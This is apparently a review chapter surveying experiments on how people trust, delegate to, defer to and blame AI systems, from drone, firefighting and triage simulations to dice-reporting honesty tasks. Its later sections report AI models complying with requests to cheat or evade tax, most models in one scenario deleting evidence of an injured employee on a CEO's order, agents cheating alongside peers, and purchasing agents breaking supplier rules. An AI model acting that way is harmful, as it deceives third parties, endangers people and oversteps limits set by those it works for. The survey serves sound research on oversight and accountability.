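The boundary is already hard to draw in AI development. Anthropic has said Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that each version of the model speeds up work on the next. Writing code is a task by Amodei's definition. He also wrote that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, but he did not say how much of the work people would have to keep doing.

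## Experiments on trust and the control people keep

Experimenters can study how much of a task people want to keep by having them work with an AI system and recording what they hand over. This question is close to the one Amodei left open. The results suggest that people often keep control over systems they trust, and that researchers don't yet have a good way to measure control.

### Trust and intended delegation

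In the video study by Chiatti and colleagues, 56 participants each completed seven trials. In each trial, they watched people doing everyday tasks and answered a question about the order of events, such as what happened after someone held a blanket. They then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. Finally, they said whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar video in future, use it but check the output themselves, or delegate the task fully. For 27 participants, the answers attributed to the AI were actually the correct ones from the test set. For another 13, the researchers had added errors.

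Participants chose to verify in 58.7% of the 392 trials, to reject the AI's help in 29.1% and to delegate fully in 12.2%. The table shows how these choices varied with trust.

| Trust rating | Reject | Verify | Delegate fully | Share delegating fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 | 12% |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 | 42% |

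Very few participants delegated fully when they rated their trust at 2 or lower. Even when they rated it at 3 or 4, they kept control in 79.3% of trials by verifying or rejecting.

The table mixes differences between people with changes in one person's trust. Some people may both trust most systems and delegate readily, which would link trust to delegation even if momentary trust didn't affect anyone's choices. Chiatti and colleagues therefore subtracted each participant's average trust from her rating in each trial. A rating of 3 counts as +0.5 for someone who averages 2.5, and as −0.5 for someone who averages 3.5. They could then test whether a person delegated more when she trusted the system more than usual.

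One extra point of trust multiplied the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation by 14.97, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.14 to 31.37. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the probability itself rises by a smaller factor. For example, a 5% chance of delegating fully would rise to about 44%. Trust can therefore have a strong effect even when there is little delegation overall, as long as most people start far from the point at which they would delegate. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, in which people delegate only once their trust passes a threshold, predicts roughly this pattern.

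The analysis controls for stable differences between people, but it doesn't prove that trust caused the choices. Participants rated their trust just before choosing, so some may have tried to make the two answers consistent. An easy video could also have both raised their trust and influenced their choice.

Participants' willingness to delegate also rose during the session, although their trust did not. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation grew by about 22% with each task, which compounds to a factor of about 3.3 between the first task and the seventh. Chiatti and colleagues did not design the study to explain this rise, and they can't tell whether participants were learning, getting comfortable or getting tired. If the pattern is real, an organisation that monitors only its staff's trust in a system could miss a gradual loss of oversight.

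Some participants also saw an editable diagram of the people, objects and actions in the video, meant to help them inspect the answer. They were more willing to delegate, but their delegation did not match their trust any more closely. The groups were small and uneven, so this is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that a tool for checking an AI system makes people feel less need to check it.

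These choices were only stated intentions and had no effect on the next trial. Participants could say they would verify an answer without having to watch the video again. The verification option could also cover anything from a quick glance to redoing the whole task. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) came closer to real delegation by observing a live trivia tournament in which teams decided whether to let an AI partner answer for them. Chiatti and colleagues now propose recording which parts of a task people hand over, how they check the results and whether they take control back, but have not yet run such a study.

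### Human and AI advisers on moral dilemmas

*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) studied decisions that people could reasonably dispute, unlike the video questions, which had correct answers. The researchers recruited 428 people online to play drone operators in a simulation. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory, while others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone where doing so might kill bystanders.

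In one rescue, participants chose between an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92. The expected numbers saved are about 28, 44 and 44, so the safest choice saves far fewer people on average. Participants had 30 seconds to decide.

Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert. Some participants received advice from the experts, while the others could veto choices the experts made. Both experts were characters in the simulation, and their recommendations were equally good, so differences in how people treated them probably reflect assumptions about humans and machines.

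Participants rated both experts on Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, which separates performance trust from moral trust. They gave the AI a higher score for capability (5.66 against 5.15) and the human a higher score for moral trustworthiness (5.00 against 4.46). They could also answer that a word such as "sincere" did not fit. For each moral word, an average of about 121 participants gave this answer for the AI, compared with about 45 for the human. The moral scores exclude these answers, so the AI's 4.46 comes only from people who were willing to rate a machine's morals. Many of the rest may have agreed with Bryson and Ryan that moral trust doesn't apply to machines.

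Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that participants accepted the AI's recommendations more often than the human's. The figures for each decision support a weaker conclusion:

| Decision | Followed the human expert | Followed the AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 54% | 61% |
| 4 | 57% | 62% |

Only the differences in the last two decisions were statistically significant. Averaged over all four, participants followed the human expert 53% of the time and the AI 54%. They may have come to prefer the AI after seeing it make no obvious mistakes, though the human expert made none either. The study shows more clearly that lower moral trust didn't stop people from relying on the AI for moral decisions.

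Participants also held the AI less responsible for deaths than the human expert, rating it 2.64 against 4.39 on a seven-point scale, and assigned some responsibility to its programmers and sellers. They held themselves equally responsible whether they worked with the AI or the human expert.

Whether the expert advised or decided made no detectable difference to trust or reliance. The expert's role may still matter, because the estimate for reliance was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068) and its confidence interval ran from practically no effect to a doubling of the odds.

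### An agent that chooses when to ask

System autonomy did make a difference in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025). Each of the 72 participants, recruited from a Dutch university and personal contacts, carried out two simulated firefighting missions with a robot. The robot searched a burning building and decided whether it or the participant should make each difficult decision, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue someone. The participant could take a decision from the robot or return one to it.

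The robot estimated how morally sensitive each situation was on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas that the researchers had fitted to other people's ratings. For sending in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula was

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*.

*R* is the number of minutes before the building might collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. With 40 minutes left, a temperature above the threshold and a victim far from the source, *M* is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47.

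One version of the robot, the *low-autonomy agent*, handed over every decision that scored above 3.5 to the human, so it would have handed over this one. The *high-autonomy agent* handed over only decisions above 5.0, so it would have made this one itself. The low-autonomy agent gave participants 71% of the decisions, and the high-autonomy agent gave them 19%. The researchers set the cut-offs on either side of 4.2, the point at which people in an earlier survey became uncomfortable with a robot deciding.

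Participants had more moral trust in the low-autonomy agent (5.81 versus 5.44 out of 7) and overrode its allocations less often. Their trust in the two agents' capability did not differ significantly. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the agents, and 22 of those preferred the low-autonomy one. That is less than a third of all participants, which only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that people prefer more involvement.

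The low-autonomy agent also scored higher on meaningful human control, at 50.6% against 46.9%. The score combines five measures:

- how much control participants felt they had
- how well they knew the situation
- how well they understood the agent
- how appropriately they intervened
- how responsible they felt

Verhagen and colleagues used the lowest of the five scores as the overall score because they reasoned that control is only as good as its weakest part. Someone who scored 80% for felt control but 45% for understanding the agent could score no more than 45% overall. Understanding was the most common weak point.

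The way interventions were scored accounts for some of the difference between the agents. A participant who never intervened would have got full marks with the low-autonomy agent, because it already handed over every decision above 3.5. With the high-autonomy agent, the same participant would have lost marks for not taking back decisions between 4.2 and 5.0. She may have had less control with the high-autonomy agent, but she behaved the same way with both.

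With the high-autonomy agent, participants took back only 27% of the decisions that scored 4.2 or more. They took decisions back more often when the agent listed the possible good and bad consequences of each option than when it gave no extra information or showed which factors had raised the score. The effect was small overall, but with the high-autonomy agent it grew as decisions became more morally sensitive. One participant explained that an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions. A list of consequences may remind people what is at stake, while a chart of factors mostly shows how the software works. But the researchers wrote the lists by hand before the experiment, and a real system would have to produce them during a fire.

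### Why the findings on system autonomy differ

Tolmeijer and colleagues found no effect of system autonomy on trust, while Verhagen and colleagues found an effect on moral trust. Both studies used the same trust questionnaire, so some other difference between the experiments probably explains the different results.

The difference in autonomy was much smaller in the drone study than in the firefighting study. Whether the expert advised or decided, drone study participants saw every decision along with a recommended option they could reject. In the firefighting study, the low-autonomy agent gave participants nearly four times as many decisions as the high-autonomy agent. Participants working with the high-autonomy agent had to notice when it was about to make an important decision and then interrupt it.

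The wording of the instructions and the division of authority may also have mattered. Participants in the drone study were told in the instructions that they were ultimately responsible, whichever role the expert had. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that this and the similar design of the two versions may explain why autonomy had so little effect. Participants in the firefighting study could also override the agent, but the agent first decided which choices were sensitive enough to need a human. That decision is partly a moral judgement, so a participant who disagreed with it had a reason to doubt the agent's ethics without doubting its skill.

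Verhagen and colleagues were also more likely to detect a small effect, because each participant worked with both agents and rated each one right after using it. In the drone study, each participant saw only one level of autonomy and rated the human and AI experts side by side at the end. This may have drawn attention to the difference between human and machine and away from how much authority the expert had.

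The studies also measured different behaviour. Following a drone expert means accepting its answer to a dilemma, while accepting a firefighting agent's allocation means agreeing with it about who should decide. A person could refuse to let the agent decide and still think it would have decided well.

The two studies can't show which of these plausible explanations is right. Researchers could find out by changing one feature at a time, for example by having the high-autonomy firefighting agent display each decision for approval.

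### Three kinds of control in simulated triage

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested arrangements much like those in the example of the last intensive-care bed. In February 2021, when there were fears that Dutch hospitals would run out of beds, 21 people without medical training played doctors in a simulated pandemic. They had three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and a rapid stream of patients.

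Each participant first worked alone, then with an AI agent in three ways, in random order. In one, the agent gave information and advice. In another, the participant assigned some patients to the agent, which handed close cases back. In the third, the agent made every decision itself, following the participant's values, much as in the rule arrangement.

To learn those values, the researchers asked each participant whether age, gender, family and profession should count. The agent then combined the answers with each patient's symptoms and fitness into a score. If a participant favoured older people, women, married people and health workers, a single 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness would score 1.2 and go home. A married 62-year-old female nurse with the same symptoms and fitness would score 2.6 and get a ward bed if one was free.

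Van den Bosch and colleagues measured three kinds of control. *Subjective control* was how much control participants felt they had. *Normative control* was how often the team's decisions followed ethical guidelines, according to an experienced ambulance nurse. *Moral control* was how well the decisions matched the participant's own values.

Felt control did not differ significantly between working alone and any of the three arrangements, although the paper's abstract says participants could exercise more control when the agent advised them or shared the patients. That description better fits the normative measure, since teams followed the guidelines most often when they divided the patients and next most often when the agent advised. When the agent decided everything, teams followed the guidelines no more often than participants working alone.

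Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that following guidelines is weak evidence of human control, because a team can follow them by accident. A very good system could also follow every guideline while its supervisor paid no attention. The agent that decided alone may have done poorly partly because its scoring formula was crude, so a better agent might have reversed the ranking. Participants always worked alone first, so practice may explain some of their later improvement.

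The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that some participants broke a guideline on purpose, for example by sending a very ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone sicker. This could be good moral judgement, but the measure would count it as a loss of control.

The measure of moral control failed. Scores could run from −1 to +1, but the averages were close to zero in every arrangement, even when the agent itself applied the participant's stated values. The researchers think simple questions about age or marital status didn't capture what people cared about. The agent's formula also gave much more weight to the severity of a patient's symptoms than to social factors, so a score based only on social factors could easily fail to reflect the values the agent was applying.

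When the agent decided everything, participants reported less moral strain than in any other condition and found the task less believable. Their feeling of control did not fall significantly, so letting a machine make the hard choices may relieve people without making them feel less in control.

### Decisions under time pressure

Overseers often have to act quickly, and time pressure might lead people to let an AI system make their moral choices. Research on decisions made without AI also suggests that time pressure could matter. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* describes evidence that hurried people rely more on intuitive rules, such as never harming anyone, because they have less capacity to weigh outcomes.

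Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Acting as drone pilots, they had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. Some scenarios were clear, while in others an attack offered a military advantage but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure.

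Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly didn't and 60% of the morally difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of time pressure on these choices, but people felt less responsible when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, average responsibility ratings fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4 seconds, and from 75.2 without AI to 69.1 with it. Both drops were small, and participants still felt largely responsible for what they did.

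*Split-Second Decisions* reports a related experiment with difficult scenarios that five military officers helped select. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not increase this effect.

By contrast, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure increased reliance on AI in a pathology task without a moral dilemma. It measured reliance by how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, and the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. People may be more reluctant to let AI influence their moral choices than their estimates, but the experiments differ in too many ways to establish this. Small changes in reliance are harder to detect in a yes-or-no decision to attack than in an estimate, which can move slightly towards the AI's. Fifteen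 seconds may also be too short for much moral reflection, so people in both conditions of the military experiment may have been rushed.

### Simulated stakes and self-reported control

These experiments were simulations, with no real deaths and no patients' families for participants to face. They can show that one arrangement leads to more overrides than another under the same conditions, but not how often doctors would override a system in real practice or whether they would keep checking it after six months.

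In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. Real responsibility might therefore make people more careful than they are in a simulation. But a hospital also has long shifts, staff shortages and managers who want quick decisions, which could make people check less. It is hard to say which influence would be stronger.

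Some researchers have made the stakes or the setting more realistic. Hüholt and Szech (2026) let participants delegate a real donation decision to AI. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, points out that most earlier research used short interactions and dilemmas with only two options. A participant who can only choose to attack or hold fire can't ask for more information or call a superior, though these may be the most important forms of control in practice.

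People can also be wrong when they report how much control they have. A nurse may feel fully in control of a dosing system because she has never needed the stop button and so doesn't know it is broken. She also can't tell from the system's good behavior alone whether it tracks her reasons.

The questionnaires also measure things other than control. Van den Bosch and colleagues asked participants whether their decisions had distributed care well, and they admit that a participant could agree while having little control over the agent. Verhagen and colleagues asked about time pressure, discomfort and how hard it was to keep an overview. Someone who makes most of the decisions herself may report more of all three than someone who leaves those decisions to a machine, so she could score lower on such a questionnaire because she has more control.

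Researchers could test control more directly by changing the participant's instructions and checking whether the system's decisions change too. They could also plant bad decisions and count how many she catches and how many good ones she wrongly reverses. Asking her how much control she feels would still be useful, because someone who feels in control but catches few planted errors is unlikely to ask for help.

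## Experiments on moral advice, delegation and blame

A person can change her mind about a moral question because an AI system's reasons convinced her, or just because the system recommended something. Critics of moral deference worry only about the second case. Advice usually contains both reasons and a recommendation, so it takes an experiment to tell which one changed her mind.

### Whether an AI's reasons persuade people

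In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three experiments on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Participants, all in the UK, marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

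In the first experiment, 189 people read short pieces of advice. The language model GPT-4o wrote all of it, but some participants were told that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' drone study, people also followed the AI despite giving it lower ratings.

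The second experiment tested whether a bad record makes people discount an AI's advice. Its 490 participants first asked questions of AdviceAI, a system the researchers had set up to be either helpful or useless. When someone asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the helpful version. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma. In the researchers' statistical model, selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever version they had used. Lange's conditions for deferring to AI depend heavily on its track record, but these participants seem to have ignored that record when deciding.

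In the third experiment, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price. Advice without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons did not significantly increase this effect. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer separately for each response, accepting a recommendation if nothing looks wrong with it. They report that Krügel and colleagues also found that adding a justification made AI advice no more persuasive, in a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others.

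The conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. Across the people who read good reasons or none, the average shift was 8.4 points, so those who read good reasons must have moved roughly 10, about three points more than those who read none. The experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference of that size. A bare recommendation can also prompt people to think of reasons themselves. The version without reasons repeated that the laptop could sell for $300 online, and readers can easily see why that matters, so some may have changed their minds after thinking again about the money rather than simply deferring to the advice.

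The reversal after absurd reasons should be interpreted more cautiously, because the researchers had not predicted it when they registered the study. It also shows only that people notice nonsense. An AI system that gives bad moral advice will usually give a plausible reason for it, so checking for obvious absurdity won't catch the bad advice.

The advice also shifted people's answers but did not reverse most of them. Among participants who read good reasons or no reasons, the average answer fell from 25 to 17, still on the altruistic side. A shift of that size matters most for someone already close to undecided, as a doctor may be when two patients have similar claims to a bed.

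### Sharing a decision or sharing its reasons

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested whether people prefer an adviser who agrees with their decision for reasons they reject, or one who starts from their values and reaches a different decision. The 121 participants, from the US and UK, filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers that the researchers had matched to those values.

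One dilemma concerns a parent who must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For a participant who valued family highly, the replies followed this pattern:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her decision and reasons | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children | 31% |
| Shares only her decision | Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer | 29% |
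| Shares only her reasons | Take the promotion | The extra money is how you will care for them | 40% |

The last column shows which adviser participants would want to ask about a similar decision, across all eight dilemmas. The paper suggests that people may value an alternative that still starts from what they care about.

A simpler possible explanation is that many participants just picked an adviser who agreed with them. The researchers inferred each participant's "decision" from the questionnaire and did not ask what she would do, so some may have favoured the alternative. Two advisers recommended the inferred decision, and together they received 60% of the choices. Only one recommended the alternative, so anyone who favoured it had only one adviser who agreed with her. A fourth adviser, who recommended the alternative for reasons the participant didn't share, would help to separate the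 explanations.

The results are clearer about what people would let an adviser do. Participants considered new tasks, such as responding to a conflict with someone close or screening job candidates, and could refuse all three advisers. They did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting tasks involved different situations, but the consulting and acting tasks were the same, so the rise from 12% to 38% probably reflects the adviser's role. Participants also no longer preferred the adviser who shared only their reasons, and had no clear favourite for any role.

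Participants with stronger preferences between the competing values were more reluctant to let an AI draft for them. The third with the weakest preferences refused 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the third with the strongest. All these choices were hypothetical, and participants could not see what the adviser would do in the new task.

Refusing to let an AI system act also gives less protection than it may seem to. Someone who consults the system and then acts herself keeps control of the action, but if Landes and colleagues are right, a recommendation without reasons may still change what she does.

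### Cheating through a machine

People may also behave differently once a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each reported 1, two cents for each 2 and so on. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

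Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered each result | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose the number the machine should report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
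| Goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

These figures held in two experiments. In one, 597 people had to use the method they were given. In the other, which had 801 participants, those with access to a machine could still report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated regardless of the method on offer, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as the people who had no choice.

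Their explanation is that cheating has a *moral cost*. People don't like to see themselves as dishonest, or to have others see them that way, and many will give up some money to avoid it. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the machine to work out which results to change, and can tell herself that she only asked for a good result.

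A participant who used the dial had just as much control over the money as one who wrote rules. The dial set a target for the total, between 35 and 60, and the program altered rolls at random until it reached the target. A participant who chose maximum profit got 60 cents, exactly as if she had written six rules, each to report a six. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, calls this "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

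Honesty also fell from 95% to 75% when people had to write explicit rules, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had not expected this drop. Perhaps people find it easier to lie when something else delivers the lie, even if they have dictated every word.

The figure of 15% is close to what chance would produce. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. But random settings would also have put only about 14% of people at maximum profit. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of the cheaters in this group cheated as much as they could, which is more than a quarter of everyone who used the dial. Many people therefore chose profit deliberately. It is harder to say how many of those who chose a middle setting thought of it as cheating.

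Nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying. Behaviour in this task does predict some real dishonesty, such as dodging fares on public transport. But larger sums would make lying more tempting and also make it feel more wrong, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger. The ranking of the methods is therefore a better guide to what people would do with an expense claim than the percentages are.

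### Who refuses a dishonest request

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, much as they would a colleague. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die task, once for a human agent and once for a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. Participants did not request significantly more cheating from machines than from humans.

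The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents for doing what the writer wanted. Both kinds of agent nearly always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of human agents complied, compared with 93% of machine agents. The machines still complied when they received instructions meant for humans, so differences in wording don't explain the gap.

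In a second task, cheating had an identifiable loser. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61%. In this task, people did intend slightly more cheating when they instructed a machine. On average, they wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human agent.

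These results suggest that human subordinates provide an unplanned safeguard. If a company's managers made 100 fully dishonest requests a year, human staff would carry out 42 of them and GPT-4 would carry out 93, at the rates in the die task. Replacing the staff with GPT-4 would therefore more than double the number of dishonest acts, even if the managers were no less honest than before. A company that replaces its clerks with software might see the clerks' refusals as an inefficiency and recognize their value only afterwards.

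### Guardrails and newer models

Köbis and colleagues then tried to make GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 refuse requests to cheat. Without extra safeguards, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die task, and each of the other models complied with 98%. The researchers added one of three messages: a general statement that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, a specific statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a prohibition on misreporting rolls under any circumstances. They placed each message either in the system's background instructions, which users don't see, or at the end of the user's request.

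GPT-4 mostly refused after any of these messages, wherever they appeared. The three newer models mostly kept complying unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's request. That is an awkward place for a safeguard, because people who want to cheat won't add it themselves. An employer's software could add it automatically, but someone would first have to anticipate each form of cheating and write a prohibition against it. In the tax task, milder reminders at the end of the request also worked for every model except Llama, perhaps because tax evasion is a familiar kind of wrongdoing.

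All four models are now old. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) ran a harsher test on 16 models in January 2026, giving each the same scenario ten times. The model monitors staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to protect profits and obey the chief executive. An employee who has found evidence of fraud goes to meet the chief executive and then writes that he is trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the model to delete the employee's messages.

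Twelve of the models each deleted evidence in at least half of their runs, and together they did so in 105 of 120 runs. The other four, GPT-5.2, o3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs. One scenario can't establish how a model behaves in general, and some models may have recognised that it was a test. Rivasseau did not give the order to human staff, so the study doesn't show whether people would have refused more often.

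Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appears in both studies, refused every time to cover up violence but agreed almost every time to lie about dice rolls. A model's refusal to take part in a serious crime is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse to pad an expense claim. Requests for small dishonesty are probably also more common.

Tests of more recent models show large differences between developers. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) measured how often AI agents cheated when working with a silent, honest or dishonest teammate. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time with an honest teammate and 98% with a dishonest one. Because the experiment tested the influence of teammates rather than obedience to a dishonest user, its results don't update the figures from the die task, but they do show that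 newer models are not uniformly more honest. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes cases in which frontier models assisted fraud, though case studies can't show how often this happens.

### Blame when nobody knows who made the mistake

When a person and an AI system cause harm together, it may be unclear which of them went wrong. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this problem with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake while processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was a person, and the other was either another person or an AI system. The story did not indicate which member was at fault.

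Participants held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI. In the last experiment, people who imagined being the employee rated their own responsibility at 56 out of 100 with an AI partner and 45 with a human one. People who judged somebody else gave ratings of 64 and 55 respectively. The severity of the harm made no significant difference to this shift, which was much the same for a filing error that made another team work overtime as for falsifying clients' finances.

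Nyilasy and colleagues think the shift occurs because people see AI as less autonomous, bound by its role and instructions, and so assume that the human was free to question or overrule it. In the experiment that measured this, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the shift. Neither a sense of threat to the employee's self-worth nor beliefs about whether the AI has a mind explained it. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The researchers also did not register their predictions in advance.

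Most of these ratings came from a slider with the human at one end and the partner at the other, so anyone who thought an AI bore little responsibility had to assign more to the human. In the drone study, which used separate ratings, people rated their own responsibility the same with either kind of expert. The shift may therefore partly reflect a belief that machines can't be responsible, rather than a harsher view of the person. In the one experiment where the slider ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", the difference was smaller, at 7 points.

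Accepting blame also has no consequences for participants in an imagined bank, whereas a real loan officer who might lose her job has a strong reason to blame the software. The judgements of outsiders are more informative, since they have no job to protect in real cases either, and they too shifted responsibility towards the human. This gives some support to the idea of a moral crumple zone, at least where nobody can establish what happened.

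### Blame when the AI chose the means

People judge differently when they know who decided what. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI system that hacks bank accounts to get money. In one version, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI decides to hack. In a third, the AI also sets the goal of making money, to gain more influence over society. Participants gave the user and the AI separate ratings from 0 to 100.

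| Who chose | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Causal role: user | Causal role: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 |

Blame depended heavily on the choice of means and hardly at all on the choice of goal. Users who had chosen neither still received a rating of about 50. Participants seem to have thought that someone who starts such a system bears some responsibility for whatever it does.

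These findings seem to conflict with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, but one explanation may account for both. When people don't know who made the harmful choice, they assume it was the human, because they think of AI as following instructions. When they learn that the AI made the choice, they blame the AI more.

People still blame an AI less than they blame a human for the same action. Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack. Participants rated the human's blame at about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. They rated the AI that had only asked for money at about 25, half the rating for a human user who had made the same request.

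How the system was described also affected how much participants blamed the user. When the story mentioned a developer who had skipped security tests, participants judged the user, but not the AI, less harshly. When the story split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. A company could therefore influence whom the public blames for an accident by how it describes its product afterwards.

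These findings don't settle whether there are responsibility gaps, and they come from a narrow group of people. All the experiments with human participants described here used Prolific, an online panel, and drew mainly on people in the US and UK. Attitudes to authority, honesty and machines vary between countries, and people who regularly take paid surveys may be more used than most to judging brief stories about strangers.

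### Controlling the goal without choosing the means

The participant who turned the dial to maximum profit controlled the result but did not choose which rolls to falsify. A person acting for herself usually controls the result and chooses the acts that produce it. Delegation lets her control the result while leaving those choices to the delegate, and the experiments suggest that many people find this comfortable.

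Meaningful human control doesn't rule out false reports, because a system can meet the tracking condition by responding to bad reasons. The machine in the die task responded to the user's wish for money, and she knew roughly how it worked because the researchers had explained it. By this standard, she is responsible for the false reports even if she tells herself otherwise.

It is less certain whether other people would hold someone responsible if she told an AI to "maximise profit" while hoping for fraud. The user who asked an AI for money and got hacking received much less blame than the user who ordered the hacking, but the first user's request was innocent. Someone who hopes for fraud is in a different moral position, and neither study tested how people judge her. They might blame her as much as if she had ordered the fraud, provided they knew she wanted it. A vague instruction makes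 her intention hard to prove, although Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than speaking privately to a colleague.

The same thing could happen without any wish to cheat. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes AI purchasing agents that had to buy from certified suppliers and also save the company money. Under pressure to complete the task, they weighed the rule against the savings. The manager in such a case asked only for a good price. A hospital manager might tell an AI system to maintain the intensive-care unit's income, and the system might start to favour well-insured patients for the last bed. She would probably never have written that rule herself. One moral advantage of rules over goals is that a doctor who sets an explicit criterion has to look at it first.

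Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. They also suggest having people do the task themselves by default, which 74% of participants said they would prefer in future. Where delegation is worthwhile, a system could show how it plans to do the task and ask for approval before it acts. The person who turned the dial would then see "die shows 1, report 6" and have to accept or reject it. The purchasing agents openly justified their violations, so users would often have an explanation to read. But nobody in these experiments had to approve the system's plan, and people who clicked through the approval screen without reading it would be as detached from the decision as before.

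## Surveys, interviews and records of real use

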